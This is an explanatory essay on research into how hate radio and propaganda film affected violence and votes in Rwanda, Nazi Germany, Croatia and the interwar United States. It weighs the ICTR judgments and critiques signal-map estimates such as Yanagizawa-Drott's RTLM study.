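The judges who tried RTLM's founders took a much stronger view of the media's role than Straus does. Navanethem Pillay, who presided, accepted that the president's death had triggered the killings, but she called RTLM, Ngeze's newspaper *Kangura* and Barayagwiza's party "the bullets and the gun", according to *Ngeze and Nahimana Get Life Sentences, Barayagwiza to Serve 27 Yrs*. Crimes of War (2003) quotes her telling Nahimana that he had caused thousands of deaths "without a firearm, machete or any physical weapon".

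Testimony to the ICTR shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the broadcasts from that of orders given in person. One witness described about 15 militiamen at a roadblock with machetes, grenades, guns and a radio tuned to RTLM, which was urging them to pursue Tutsi. The witness also heard Barayagwiza, two or three metres away, tell the men to kill any Tutsi who could not show the right party cards.

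According to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007), the appeal judges held that the evidence did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that broadcasts before 6 April had contributed significantly to the killing. They upheld the finding that later broadcasts had, but rejected any such finding for *Kangura*.

The date affected both founders' convictions. The judges saw no evidence that Nahimana had played an active part in the broadcasts after 6 April that instigated killings, so they reversed his conviction for genocide. They still held him responsible for incitement because he could have stopped or punished his staff and did not. The judges also reversed Barayagwiza's convictions for genocide and incitement over RTLM because the evidence did not establish that he controlled its journalists after 6 April. He remained guilty of genocide for his part in supervising roadblocks and instructing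 the militiamen there to kill Tutsi. The new sentences were 30 years for Nahimana and 32 for Barayagwiza, according to *ICTR/Weekly Summary* (2007).

A "significant contribution" is a legal threshold, which the broadcasts could meet by causing a tenth of the violence or much more. The judges found only that the evidence on the earlier broadcasts fell short of criminal proof, not that those broadcasts were harmless. The incitement convictions are even weaker evidence of effects, because that crime is complete once the words are broadcast, whether or not anyone acts on them.

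### How far this conflicts with the 10 percent estimate

Straus concludes that RTLM had some effect on the genocide but was not its main cause. The republished version of his article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), describes the effects as "conditional and marginal", with radio prompting a limited number of attacks, emboldening hardliners and reinforcing face-to-face recruitment. An estimate of about a tenth is roughly consistent with this.

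The survey's 15 percent counts perpetrators who said radio led them to kill, while the regression's 10 percent estimates participation that would not have happened without RTLM. Suppose RTLM persuades one man to form a militia, and he recruits nine others door to door. If none of the ten would otherwise have taken part, the station accounts for all of them, but only the first man will tell an interviewer that radio led him to kill. Now suppose three other men say radio moved them, though their neighbours would have recruited them anyway. They add three to the survey's count without changing the regression's estimate.

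The starting dates do not contradict the estimate either, because RTLM could have increased the number of participants in a village without changing the day the killing began.

Recruitment in person also fits the geographic pattern of the estimated effects. In Tare the link between neighbours faded within 300 metres, so most such influence would stay inside a village and be included in the estimated effect of that village's own radio coverage. Militias could walk to the next hill, which may be why only militia violence shows a spillover. The estimated share of violence attributed to RTLM is also largest for militia violence, which fits Straus's finding that the men who blamed the radio had been more violent and had more often been leaders. This explanation is only plausible, because the spillover estimate is fragile and Straus's survey was not designed to test it.

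The interviews contradict a common reading of the estimate, that some 51,000 people heard RTLM and decided to kill. They also make Pillay's image of the bullets and the gun hard to accept for most of the country, where the men who came to the door mattered more than the radio.

If RTLM increased the killing, much of the increase probably came in April, so jamming the station would have had to begin within days of the president's death to prevent it.

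## What did radio do to votes and persecution in Nazi Germany?

While the Weimar government controlled the news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with a radio signal than in places without one. Once Hitler controlled the stations, it grew faster there. Adena and colleagues found both effects using the same kind of signal map that Yanagizawa-Drott used for Rwanda. They also found that under the dictatorship, exposure to radio was associated with more persecution of Jews on average, but with less in towns that had little history of anti-Semitism.

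### The same transmitters under opposite messages

The state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924, which at first aired mainly concerts, plays, lectures, sport and weather reports. In 1929 German nationalists campaigned for a referendum to renounce the Treaty of Versailles, which obliged Germany to pay reparations. The government responded with political broadcasts and gave airtime to other parties, but not to the Nazis or the Communists. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same transmitters carried Nazi propaganda.

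Adena and colleagues measured radio exposure by local subscription rates, which were available for 1931 to 1933, and by predicted signal strength, which they could calculate for every locality from 1928 to 1938. Reception improved in many towns over these years as the network expanded.

The German results are harder to dismiss than the Rwandan ones because the message changed. A hidden difference between places with good and bad reception could explain the results only if it reduced Nazi support until January 1933 and increased it five weeks later. Lasting features of a town, such as its religion or wealth, are unlikely to do that.

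But a lasting feature of a town can start to affect votes in a new way. Suppose the signal was strongest around industrial cities where many people voted Communist. The arrest of Communist leaders early in 1933 would have weakened the party most in those places, and the Nazi share might have jumped there even without radio. Adena and colleagues show that radio had no effect on outcomes from before it carried political news, and their tests suggest that unmeasured differences between towns are unlikely to explain the results. But the check on earlier outcomes cannot detect a difference that began to matter only in 1933, so the estimates for 1930 to 1932 are probably more reliable than the one for March 1933.

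### Votes for and against the Nazis

In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2 percent of the vote, up from 2.6 percent in 1928. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio they would have won 22.3 percent. By that estimate, the government's broadcasts cut the party's rise by about a fifth. The researchers suggest that a result so close to the Social Democrats' 24.5 percent could have strengthened the Nazis in bargaining over the choice of chancellor as early as 1930. This is speculation about how politicians would have reacted, and it assumes the Social Democrats' share would have stayed the same, although some of the extra Nazi votes might have come from them.

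The Nazis still won 37.3 percent of the vote in July 1932 and became the largest party, even though they had no access to radio and it was used against them. Goebbels nevertheless claimed in August 1933 that they could not have taken power without radio. Hitler became chancellor through later negotiations between President Paul von Hindenburg and a former chancellor, Franz von Papen, who had hoped to restrain the Nazis.

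The Nazi share of the vote rose from 33.1 percent in November 1932 to 43.9 percent in March 1933. Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have been 41.0 percent without radio from January onward. Radio would then account for 2.9 of the 10.8 points the party gained, or a little over a quarter. That is a large effect for five weeks of broadcasting, especially since Nazi propaganda at the time was aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. But the Nazis would still have been the largest party without those broadcasts, and they lacked a majority of their own either way.

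Radio was only one of the advantages the Nazis gained in those five weeks. They banned Communist and socialist newspapers and violently attacked Social Democratic meetings. After a fire at the Reichstag, the parliament building, in late February, an emergency decree suspended most civil liberties and restricted the press, and the authorities arrested the Communist leaders. Germans voted a week later. The calculation takes these conditions as given, as the Rwandan estimate does with the coup and the militias. The 2.9 points are what radio added to a campaign in which many opponents were in prison or had lost their newspapers. Radio might have added more or less to a free campaign.

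Adena and colleagues found similar changes of direction in other outcomes:

| Period | Radio's political message | Outcome | Association with radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | For the government | Support for the nationalist referendum | Lower |
| 1932 | For the government | Hindenburg's vote in the presidential election | Higher |
| Before 1933 | None, then for the government | Nazi party membership | No effect |
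| 1928–1932 | None, then for the government | Discrimination against Jews | Lower, but imprecise |
| 1933 | For the Nazis | Nazi party membership | Higher |
| 1933–1934 | For the Nazis | Discrimination against Jews | Higher |

The rise in membership does not by itself show that radio converted people to Nazism, even though joining a party takes more commitment than voting for it. By 1933 the Nazis were in power, so people also had practical reasons to join. Broadcasts that made the new government look permanent could have brought in opportunists as well as believers.

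### Hitler's speeches

The Nazis had no access to radio before 1933, so they relied heavily on rallies, and above all on Hitler's speeches. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) tested whether those speeches won votes. They identified 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and March 1933, and estimated total attendance at 4.5 million or more.

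Hitler chose populous places for his speeches, often in districts where a few votes could win or lose a seat, and from 1932 he favoured towns near an airfield. Simply comparing places he visited with places he did not would therefore mislead. Selb and Munzert calculated how likely each county was to receive a visit, matched counties within ten kilometres of a speech with others that had been about equally likely to get one, and compared how the vote had changed in each. They excluded possible matches between ten and twenty kilometres from a speech, because people there might have travelled to hear him.

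Most of the estimated effects were no more than 1 percent of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any differed clearly from zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its greatest gains, the estimated effect on the Nazi vote was negative. Crowds ranged from 400 people in a gym to about 100,000 at a sports field in Hamburg, but larger events had no noticeably greater effect.

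Hitler's early speeches seem to have kept some people from voting. In 1930, the change in turnout was 2.4 percentage points lower in the counties he visited than elsewhere, which tended to hurt the Communists. Selb and Munzert think the reason may have been the violence that accompanied Nazi events rather than anything Hitler said.

The only clear gain in votes came in the presidential runoff of April 1932, when Hitler won extra votes where he appeared, but far too few to change the result. Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days by decree and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and spoke at 21 events.

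These findings make it hard to explain the rise of the Nazis by Hitler's speeches. The method would miss any effect that reached the whole country through newspapers, but Selb and Munzert consider this a minor problem, since most public media were hostile to him and the party's own national paper sold few copies. They measured what his visits added to the rest of the Nazi campaign, so other local propaganda may have been more effective. The study provides little evidence about the election of March 1933, because it records only 36 appearances in the preceding four months, 16 of them for a regional election in the small state of Lippe, and by then a radio speech could reach voters far from the hall. Selb and Munzert conclude, citing the radio results, that Nazi propaganda became fully effective only as the party took control of the state and the media.

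### Persecution under the dictatorship

After the Nazis outlawed the other parties, election results could no longer show how popular the Nazis were. Adena and colleagues therefore used three measures of hostility to Jews: deportations to concentration camps before 1942, anti-Semitic open letters to Streicher's newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and the pogroms of November 1938, known as the Night of Broken Glass. Exposure to Nazi radio increased both deportations and letters. Adena and colleagues do not report an increase in the pogroms.

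They treat deportations as a sign of popular support because, in their account, most deportations before 1942 followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Deportations are the closest of the three measures to actual harm, but their number also depended on how the local police responded and how many Jews had already emigrated. The regime began mass deportations from Germany in the autumn of 1941, and these did not require a neighbour to inform on anyone. A count that runs to the end of that year may therefore include deportations that officials initiated as well as those that followed denunciations.

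The letters are better evidence of individual initiative, since nobody had to write one. But only a few people in any town would write to such a newspaper, so the number of letters is weak evidence about everyone else. Some may have written to please the authorities or to settle a personal quarrel.

The 1938 pogroms are the weakest measure of what ordinary people wanted. Nazi leaders instigated them, and party members and stormtroopers did much of the damage, so the amount of violence in a town may have depended more on the local party than on the town's radio listeners. The lack of a clear radio effect on the pogroms is therefore only weak evidence that radio did not make people more hostile.

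None of this estimates how much radio contributed to the Holocaust's death toll. The deportation figures stop before 1942, and most of the roughly six million victims lived outside Germany. German agencies organised their murder, with help from collaborators in other countries. As in Rwanda, comparing places with and without a good signal also misses any effect radio had on the leaders who gave the orders.

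### Where the broadcasts backfired

This effect is an average, and it differed sharply between towns. Adena and colleagues used research on the Black Death to measure how anti-Semitic a town had been before the Nazis. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2011) describes how people in many German towns attacked their Jewish neighbours during the plague of 1348 to 1350, while many other Jewish communities escaped violence. Towns with a medieval pogrom had more violence against Jews in the 1920s. After 1933 they deported more of their Jews, and their inhabitants wrote more letters to *Der Stürmer*.

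In some places, a pogrom nearly six centuries earlier was a poor guide to opinion in the 1930s. Voigtländer and Voth found that antisemitism persisted less in cities with much trade or immigration. Adena and colleagues therefore also used the vote for an extreme nationalist party in 1924, which reflects opinion within the listeners' lifetimes, though people may have voted for the party for reasons other than hatred of Jews.

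On either measure, Nazi radio had the greatest effect where anti-Semitism had been strong. It was also more effective where land had been unequally distributed in 1895, which the researchers take as a sign of popular discontent. But it backfired in towns that had a sizeable Jewish community and no history of anti-Semitism, where better reception meant fewer deportations and fewer letters. In Rwanda, radio's effect disappeared in the most literate communes but did not turn negative.

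Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who did not believe the broadcasts came to think worse of the regime. These listeners might have been less willing to inform on Jews, harder to intimidate, or even prepared to hide someone. The researchers take the backfire as evidence that radio changed people's minds, rather than only signalling that attacks would go unpunished.

The explanation is plausible, but the data cover only deportations and letters, not what people thought of the regime. The towns also differed in ways other than their past treatment of Jews. For example, if towns without a medieval pogrom were more often centres of trade, their inhabitants might have had business reasons to protect Jewish neighbours, or better access to other news. The evidence that prejudice made the propaganda more effective is stronger, because the pattern appears with both the medieval and the modern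 measure of prejudice.

### Schools and the Hitler Youth

Children heard Nazi propaganda from teachers and youth leaders as well as on the radio. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for its effects half a century later. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns, all of whom had German parents and grandparents. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most anti-Semitic answers, on a seven-point scale, when asked whether Jews had too much influence in the world, whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether Jews exploited their status as victims. People had to answer this way on all three questions.

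About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 4 percent of the whole sample. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimate the gap between the 1930s generation and everyone else at 5.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 3.5 to 8.0). People born in the 1920s also had more hostile views on average, but the men among them were no more likely to be extremists, perhaps because many of the most fanatical had died in the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS.

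The difference between generations was largest in towns where anti-Semitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. In towns where those parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. The gap widened by about another 4 points for every 10 percentage points of the vote the parties had won. The children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which could also have set them apart from other generations, but the pattern across towns fits indoctrination better than it fits the general experience of war.

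Prejudice therefore strengthened the effect of indoctrination on children, as it did that of radio. But the indoctrination did not backfire in towns without anti-Semitic votes. This contrast with radio is tentative, because Voigtländer and Voth counted towns where no anti-Semitic party had stood as having no such votes, and some of these towns may have been more prejudiced than they appear.

They also checked whether local propaganda explained the extra anti-Semitism of this generation. The number of radio subscribers per inhabitant in a town did not predict it, and neither did the number of cinema seats or Nazi party members. The confidence intervals were narrow, so a large radio effect is unlikely. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and the Hitler Youth probably mattered most. The official handbook for Hitler Youth instruction devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology.

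However, they reached this conclusion by elimination, because every town had Nazi schooling and there were none without it to compare. The surveys also record where people lived in 1996 or 2006, not where they grew up. Some will have moved, which would blur any lasting effect of local radio, although it did not hide the link with votes cast before 1914.

This is consistent with the findings of Adena and colleagues, who measured what people did in the 1930s and early 1940s rather than what a younger generation believed in old age. Radio could have led an adult to denounce a neighbour in 1938 without affecting the results of a survey taken in 1996. It may also have added little to what children already heard every week at school and in the Hitler Youth. Most adults had left school before the Nazis changed the lessons, so the broadcasts could have influenced them more.

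## What does hostile media do where no state is organising killing?

In Rwanda and Nazi Germany, radio supported the governments behind the violence. Economists have studied hostile media where no government was organising mass killing: Serbian radio that reached Croatian villages a decade after a war between the two peoples, an American priest's radio sermons in the 1930s, and a 1915 film that celebrated the Ku Klux Klan. The studies report effects on votes, graffiti and the growth of extremist groups. The evidence that the film also led to killings is weaker.

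### Listening to the former enemy

Croatia fought Serb forces from 1991 to 1995 for independence from Yugoslavia. The war caused about 20,000 casualties, most of them civilians, and Serb forces occupied much of the border region until the war ended. Years later, some villages there could still receive Serbian public radio, whose official mission was to strengthen Serbian national identity. About 9 percent of its coverage was about neighbouring countries, and that coverage was mainly about war and war crimes.

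The stations broadcast for Serbs in Serbia, but Croats can follow spoken Serbian about as easily as British people follow American English. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014) first checked whether Croats listened. They questioned 70 people on the main streets of nine villages. In villages where their own tests had found a signal, 74 percent listened at least occasionally. In the others, 38 percent did, and some of them may have had better receivers or listened in their cars.

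Listeners were more likely than others to enjoy Serbian music, including new songs. Croatia restricted public playing of some popular Yugoslav-era singers, but people could still hear them on Serbian radio. Many seem to have tuned in for the music and heard the politics along with it, though a survey of 70 people can only suggest this.

The Serbian broadcasts made Croats more hostile to Serbs, whereas RTLM turned its intended Hutu audience against Tutsi. The nearest Rwandan equivalent to the Croatian result would be Tutsi who came to hate Hutu after hearing RTLM. The Croatian result also differs from the backfire in some German towns, where propaganda put off people the regime was trying to win over.

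### Votes

DellaVigna and colleagues took a portable radio to the centre of 139 villages and could hear Serbian public radio in 16 of them. In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme nationalist parties won an average of 7 percent of the vote. Their share was 2.6 percentage points higher in villages with reception than in comparable villages without it (95 percent confidence interval about 1 to 4). They found a similar pattern when they used calculated signal strength instead of measured reception, and a somewhat weaker one when they extended the comparison to 417 villages.

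The main moderate nationalist party lost votes where Serbian radio was available. The Social Democrats, the major party most neutral towards Serbia, may have gained some there. The broadcasts therefore seem to have polarised voters, pushing some towards extreme nationalism and perhaps others towards the Social Democrats.

Only 16 villages received the stations, so the result is sensitive to method. Controlling for the signal each village would have received with no obstacles in the way reduced the effect measured with the portable radio to 0.8 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. The effect of calculated signal strength shrank by about a third but remained significant. There was an effect in the 2011 election, but in the main sample there was none in 2003. That election is a poor test because engineers were still repairing transmitters and many refugees had not returned.

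The American case is easier to interpret because the broadcaster told people how to vote. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, bought airtime on a national radio network and attracted about 30 million weekly listeners. He praised President Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 but was campaigning against him by 1936. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, calculated the strength of Coughlin's signal in 1,978 counties outside the South and compared similar counties in the same state.

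Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote averaged 57 percent and was 2.4 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the strength of Coughlin's radio signal. Wang also compared each county's 1936 vote with its vote in 1932, before Coughlin turned against Roosevelt. In that comparison, the same increase lowered Roosevelt's share by 3.9 points in the most Catholic quarter of counties and 2.3 points elsewhere. A stronger signal did not raise listening noticeably more in heavily Catholic states, so Catholics were probably easier for a priest to persuade, not just more likely to tune in. Wang said in the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021) that Coughlin had less effect in more literate counties, and the same pattern appears in Rwanda.

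Both studies convert their results into a persuasion rate, the share of listeners who changed their vote because of what they heard, leaving out those who would have voted that way anyway. For Coughlin, Wang divides the fall in Roosevelt's vote by the rise in regular listening for each standard deviation of signal (12.1 points). The result is then adjusted for the share of people who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt, which Wang puts at 70.7 percent:

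2.4 ÷ (12.1 × 0.707) = 0.28

Coughlin therefore persuaded about 28 percent of the listeners he could have persuaded, with a margin of error from about 11 to 46 percent. The Croatian rate is only 3 to 4 percent, but the two are not directly comparable. Wang counts only regular listeners, so any effect on occasional listeners inflates the Coughlin rate. DellaVigna and colleagues count anyone who listened at least sometimes, and their rate would roughly double if they counted only frequent listeners.

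The 70.7 percent is also implausibly high. Roosevelt won 58.4 percent in these counties, so the figure implies that Coughlin reduced his share by more than 12 points. By Wang's own estimates, a loss that large would require the signal to have made about 60 percent of people regular listeners, but only about 30 percent listened regularly. An estimate below 70.7 percent would raise the persuasion rate slightly, so the error matters mainly for claims about how much Coughlin changed the national result.

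### Graffiti and a listening experiment

Painting "Kill a Serb" on a public building is a more open form of hostility than voting for an extreme party, which is private and carries no risk for the voter. DellaVigna and colleagues found graffiti offensive to Serbs in the centres of 36 of the 139 villages. Villages with Serbian radio were 36 percentage points more likely to have such graffiti than comparable villages without it, with a margin of error running from about 5 to 68 points. A few people could have painted all the graffiti in any one village, so the result is better evidence that some people felt free to express hatred than that most of their neighbours shared it.

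To find out whether the broadcasts themselves caused hostility, DellaVigna and colleagues randomly divided 80 Croatian students into three groups. Each group heard three news items separated by two songs. All three groups heard the same first two news items, taken from a Croatian station. For the third item and the songs, the first group heard material typical of Croatian radio, the second heard material typical of B92, an independent Serbian station, and the third heard material typical of Serbian public radio.

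Both groups that heard Serbian material expressed more negative feelings about Serbs than the group that heard only Croatian radio. Their feelings about Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. The effect was larger for public radio than for B92, and the researchers conclude that nationalist content caused most of the hostility. But the significant differences they report are between each of these groups and the Croatian-radio group, not between the two, so the experiment does not firmly separate the effect of nationalism from that of simply hearing the former enemy. None of the news items mentioned the war, although one of the public-radio songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia. The students answered immediately after listening, so the experiment cannot show how long the hostility lasted.

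Serbian radio had less effect on votes in villages that had played an important part in the war or where it had disabled more people. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that people there already had vivid reasons to resent Serbs. In Germany, by contrast, anti-Semitic propaganda worked best where prejudice was already strong. The difference may be due to the outcomes measured, since propaganda could not gain an extreme party the votes of people who already supported it, but could still lead prejudiced Germans to denounce their neighbours.

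### Organisations

Coughlin's broadcasts became more anti-Semitic in the late 1930s. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, he blamed Jews for communism and defended Nazi persecution as a way to fight it. Wang used FBI records to identify which of 736 cities outside the South had a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. About 6 percent had one in 1940. An increase of one standard deviation in the strength of Coughlin's radio signal raised the probability that a city had a branch by about 12 percentage points.

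Wang ran a placebo test on branches of an earlier pro-Nazi group, the Friends of New Germany, in 1934, before Coughlin turned anti-Semitic. The estimated effect was 3.5 points and not statistically significant. But only 2 percent of cities had such a branch, and in proportion to that share, the estimate is about as large as the one for the Bund. The test is too imprecise to rule out that pro-Nazi groups were already more common in places with a good signal. The Bund result hardly changes when Wang controls for which cities had a Friends branch in 1934, which is more reassuring.

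The Ku Klux Klan grew far larger than the Bund. The original Klan had collapsed in the 1870s, but D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* portrayed its members as heroes who protected white women from Black men. The film toured 621 counties between 1915 and 1919 with its own orchestras and projectionists. William Simmons founded a second Klan in Georgia in 1915 and advertised for recruits in newspapers beside the film's showtimes. The new Klan took its white robes and burning crosses from the film, and by 1924 it had more than 4 million members.

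Ang (2023) tested whether counties that showed the film *The Birth of a Nation* were more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930. Of the counties that showed it, 56 percent had a chapter, compared with 25 percent of those that did not, but distributors had chosen prosperous towns with good theatres. Ang therefore used whether a county had a theatre in 1914 as an instrumental variable, which means it affected where the film was shown but was assumed to have no other connection with the Klan.

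Suppose that, after controls, counties with a theatre were 20 percentage points more likely to get the film and 13 points more likely to have a Klan chapter. If the film explains the whole difference in chapters, it raised the chance of having one by 13 divided by 20, or 65 points. Ang's actual estimate is 66 points, about twice the raw gap. Ang attributes the higher estimate partly to missing records of screenings and partly to the distributors' preference for wealthier places, where the Klan was weaker.

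The estimate would be too high if towns with early theatres attracted the Klan for other reasons. Ang checks for this using Kansas, where the governor banned the film. Early theatres did not predict Klan chapters there, nor did theatres that opened elsewhere after the tour. But Klan membership in Kansas was 50 to 100 percent higher than in neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri, so the organisation could clearly thrive where theatres had not shown the film. The Klan had only five recorded chapters by the end of 1919. It took off after setting up a recruiting department in 1920, which probably mattered a great deal regardless of where the film had been shown.

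Ang found that *The Birth of a Nation* had no effect on the vote for the Democrats, then the more racially conservative party. Unlike Coughlin's broadcasts, the film carried no message about whom to vote against. Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reconciliation Narratives* that it led to more patriotic and less divisive language between former Civil War enemies, and to more military enlistment. They link this reconciliation to the film's racism, which gave white Northerners and Southerners a common enemy.

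### Lynchings and race riots

Ang's study is the only one of the three that measures killing. The film reached different places at different times, so Ang could compare the weekly probability of a lynching in a county before and after it arrived, controlling for other events in the same state that week. In the first month after the film arrived, the probabilities of a lynching and of a race riot each rose about fourfold.

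The fourfold rise is based on very few events. Only 15 of the 621 counties had a lynching or riot in the year after the film arrived. The estimates imply three or four extra lynchings and one extra riot across all the counties in the first month. By the usual test, neither result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level (*p* = 0.06 for lynchings and 0.30 for riots).

Ang also assigned arrival dates at random 500 times. Only two of these false schedules produced a larger rise in lynchings than the real one, but about 7 percent produced a larger rise in riots, so the evidence on lynchings is considerably stronger. There was not much sign of violence after screenings of *Mickey*, a comedy that sold more tickets. The counties that had violence after *The Birth of a Nation* tended to have more Black residents and a history of racial violence. Ang thinks the film helped people who were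 already racist to act together.

Robert Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of “The Birth of a Nation”*, rejects Ang's claims about both the killings and the Klan. He calls the analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. The film's influence on Klan ritual is hard to deny, but the size of its effect on membership and deaths is much less certain than Ang's headline figures suggest.

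### What Rwanda had that these places lacked

RTLM's listeners had reason to treat its broadcasts as instructions, because the new government backed the station and officials repeated its message in person. Croats had no such reason to obey Serbian radio. Coughlin had a priest's authority among Catholics, but he was campaigning against the president, and in 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters forced him off the air. *The Birth of a Nation* was commercial entertainment, although President Woodrow Wilson showed it at the White House.

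Rwanda also had militias across the country and a rebel army advancing on the government. Croatia had been at peace for twelve years by the 2007 election. The United States had lynch mobs, which authorities seldom punished, but no force hunting an entire minority from house to house.

The film's estimated effect on lynchings was proportionally larger than RTLM's effect on participation in the genocide. But lynchings were so rare that a fourfold rise meant a handful of deaths, while the tenth of participation attributed to RTLM came to about 51,000 people. This difference in scale depends largely on how much violence others were already organising.

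These cases cannot show whether authority, armed groups or war mattered most. Rwanda had all three, while the Croatian villages and Coughlin's America had none in a comparable form, so any of the three could explain the contrast, as could RTLM's open calls for extermination. The studies also measured different outcomes. Nobody counted assaults on Serbs in the Croatian villages or on Jews near Coughlin's transmitters, so the studies cannot rule out that those broadcasts caused violence.

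## How reliable are estimates based on maps of radio signals?

The studies of RTLM, Nazi radio, Serbian radio and Father Coughlin all use calculated signal strength as a proxy for who heard a broadcast. The method gives good evidence that radio changed how people voted in Germany, but weaker evidence that RTLM accounted for a tenth of participation in the Rwandan genocide. The Rwandan result is only just statistically significant, and *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024) found no such link with newer data.

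### Who could hear RTLM, and who did

Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on who listened to RTLM. Danning (2018) argues in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that listening probably varied less from village to village than reception did. Researchers in Zambia and Kenya have described people carrying portable radios into the fields and listening together in bars and markets, and witnesses reported similar habits in Rwanda. Most Rwandan farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys.

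Two villages in the commune of Runyinya had predicted coverage of 5 and 13 percent. If people in both spent their days on high ground with a radio nearby, they may have heard roughly the same amount of RTLM.

Danning also points out that a third of households owned a radio, while the map implies that only a fifth of the population could receive RTLM. But the ownership figure comes from the 1991 census, two years before RTLM existed. People had bought their radios to hear Radio Rwanda, which reached most of the country.

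The argument about listening habits is stronger, but it does not explain why villages with better coverage had more people accused. If villagers without a signal at home heard RTLM elsewhere, the two groups of villages were more alike than the map implies, which should have reduced the difference in violence between them. Random errors in measuring exposure also usually pull an estimate towards zero. The national total attributed to RTLM would be too low as well, because setting coverage to zero does not remove the influence of broadcasts that people heard outside their village.

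That reasoning applies to the average of many studies, but any one study's estimate can be too high or too low. When the measure of exposure is poor and the true effect is small, an estimate reaches statistical significance only if it is larger than the true effect. A single significant result may therefore exaggerate the effect.

The errors could also be systematic. A government programme had encouraged rural Rwandans to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, and by the early 1990s an estimated 76 percent of rural households had done so. Danning suggests that the shape of the hills may have influenced which they chose. The signal model's estimates depend on the same terrain, so its errors might be larger in some kinds of village than in others.

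This would create a false effect only if the terrain also influenced the violence, for example because attackers could more easily surround houses crowded into a valley. Yanagizawa-Drott's controls for altitude and slope should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

The other radio studies are less open to the objection. Adena and colleagues had records of radio subscriptions, and DellaVigna and colleagues asked Croats what they listened to. Questioning people before and after a signal arrives is better still, though this can't be done for Rwanda in 1994. Green, Groves and Manda (2023) used this method in *The Effects of Independent Local Radio on Tanzanian Public Opinion*, around a planned extension of a station's range.

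### Does coverage help to predict violence?

Danning also tested whether knowing a village's coverage helps predict how many people were accused there. He randomly divided Yanagizawa-Drott's villages into four groups, fitted the regression to three of them and used it to predict the fourth. He did this for each group in turn, and repeated the procedure with 100 different random divisions.

His score is the probability that the model correctly predicts which of two randomly chosen villages had more people accused. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

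| | With RTLM coverage | Without it | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total violence | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.202 |
| Militia violence | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.456 |
| Individual violence | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.143 |

Coverage made almost no difference to the score. Danning concludes that either the map is a poor guide to listening or the broadcasts did not increase participation.

But the test could hardly have detected an effect as small as the one Yanagizawa-Drott estimated. Within communes, the standard deviation of coverage is only about 12 percentage points. With a coefficient of 0.484, a difference of that size changes the predicted number of accused by about 6 percent. The average village had 388 people accused, with a standard deviation of 329, so a 6 percent change would seldom affect which of two villages ranks higher. Even if the estimate is right, coverage explains only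 about half of 1 percent of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained. Such an effect would barely improve predictions for single villages, but it could still add up to tens of thousands of people across the country.

Danning worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, and a grant from the John Templeton Foundation funded his position. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, FIRE presents his findings as evidence in the debate over hate speech, though it concedes that they do not prove the broadcasts had no effect. FIRE had an interest in the conclusion, but others can check the calculation because Yanagizawa-Drott gave Danning the original data and code, and Danning published his own.

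### Comparing communes instead of villages

*Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda* (Nyseth Brehm, 2017) studied deaths in 142 communes. According to Danning, it found no significant association with RTLM coverage, whether or not the analysis accounted for radio ownership. Deaths ranged from about 100 to 55,000 per commune, and were higher in communes near the centre of the country, in those where the state faced strong opposition, and in those with low rates of marriage and formal employment.

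A comparison of whole communes can miss an effect that exists among the villages inside them. Four imaginary villages show how:

| Commune | Village | Coverage | Accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 0.6 | 220 |
| North | B | 0.4 | 200 |
| South | C | 0.2 | 440 |
| South | D | 0.0 | 400 |

In each commune, the village with better coverage has 10 percent more people accused. But the northern commune has average coverage of 0.5 and an average of 210 people accused per village, while the southern commune has average coverage of 0.1 and an average of 420. Comparing the two communes makes radio seem to reduce the number of people accused, because the comparison mixes the effect of radio with the effects of everything else that differed between north and south.

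Yanagizawa-Drott's commune effects remove those differences. A study with one observation per commune cannot include commune effects, so it can control only for larger regions and measured characteristics. It also has far fewer observations, and Nyseth Brehm counted deaths rather than participants. For these reasons, the result does not directly contradict the village estimate.

It does fit poorly with large spillovers. If radio in one village increased militia violence up to 10 kilometres away, much of the increase would occur within the same commune, so comparing communes should capture more of it than comparing villages.

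The 2024 study by Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues is a more serious challenge because they used new data on RTLM's coverage and, by their account, more accurate measures of participation than earlier research. They found no significant association between coverage and the level of participation, but they found that killing was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage. They suggest that the broadcasts helped create the critical mass of people who started the violence locally.

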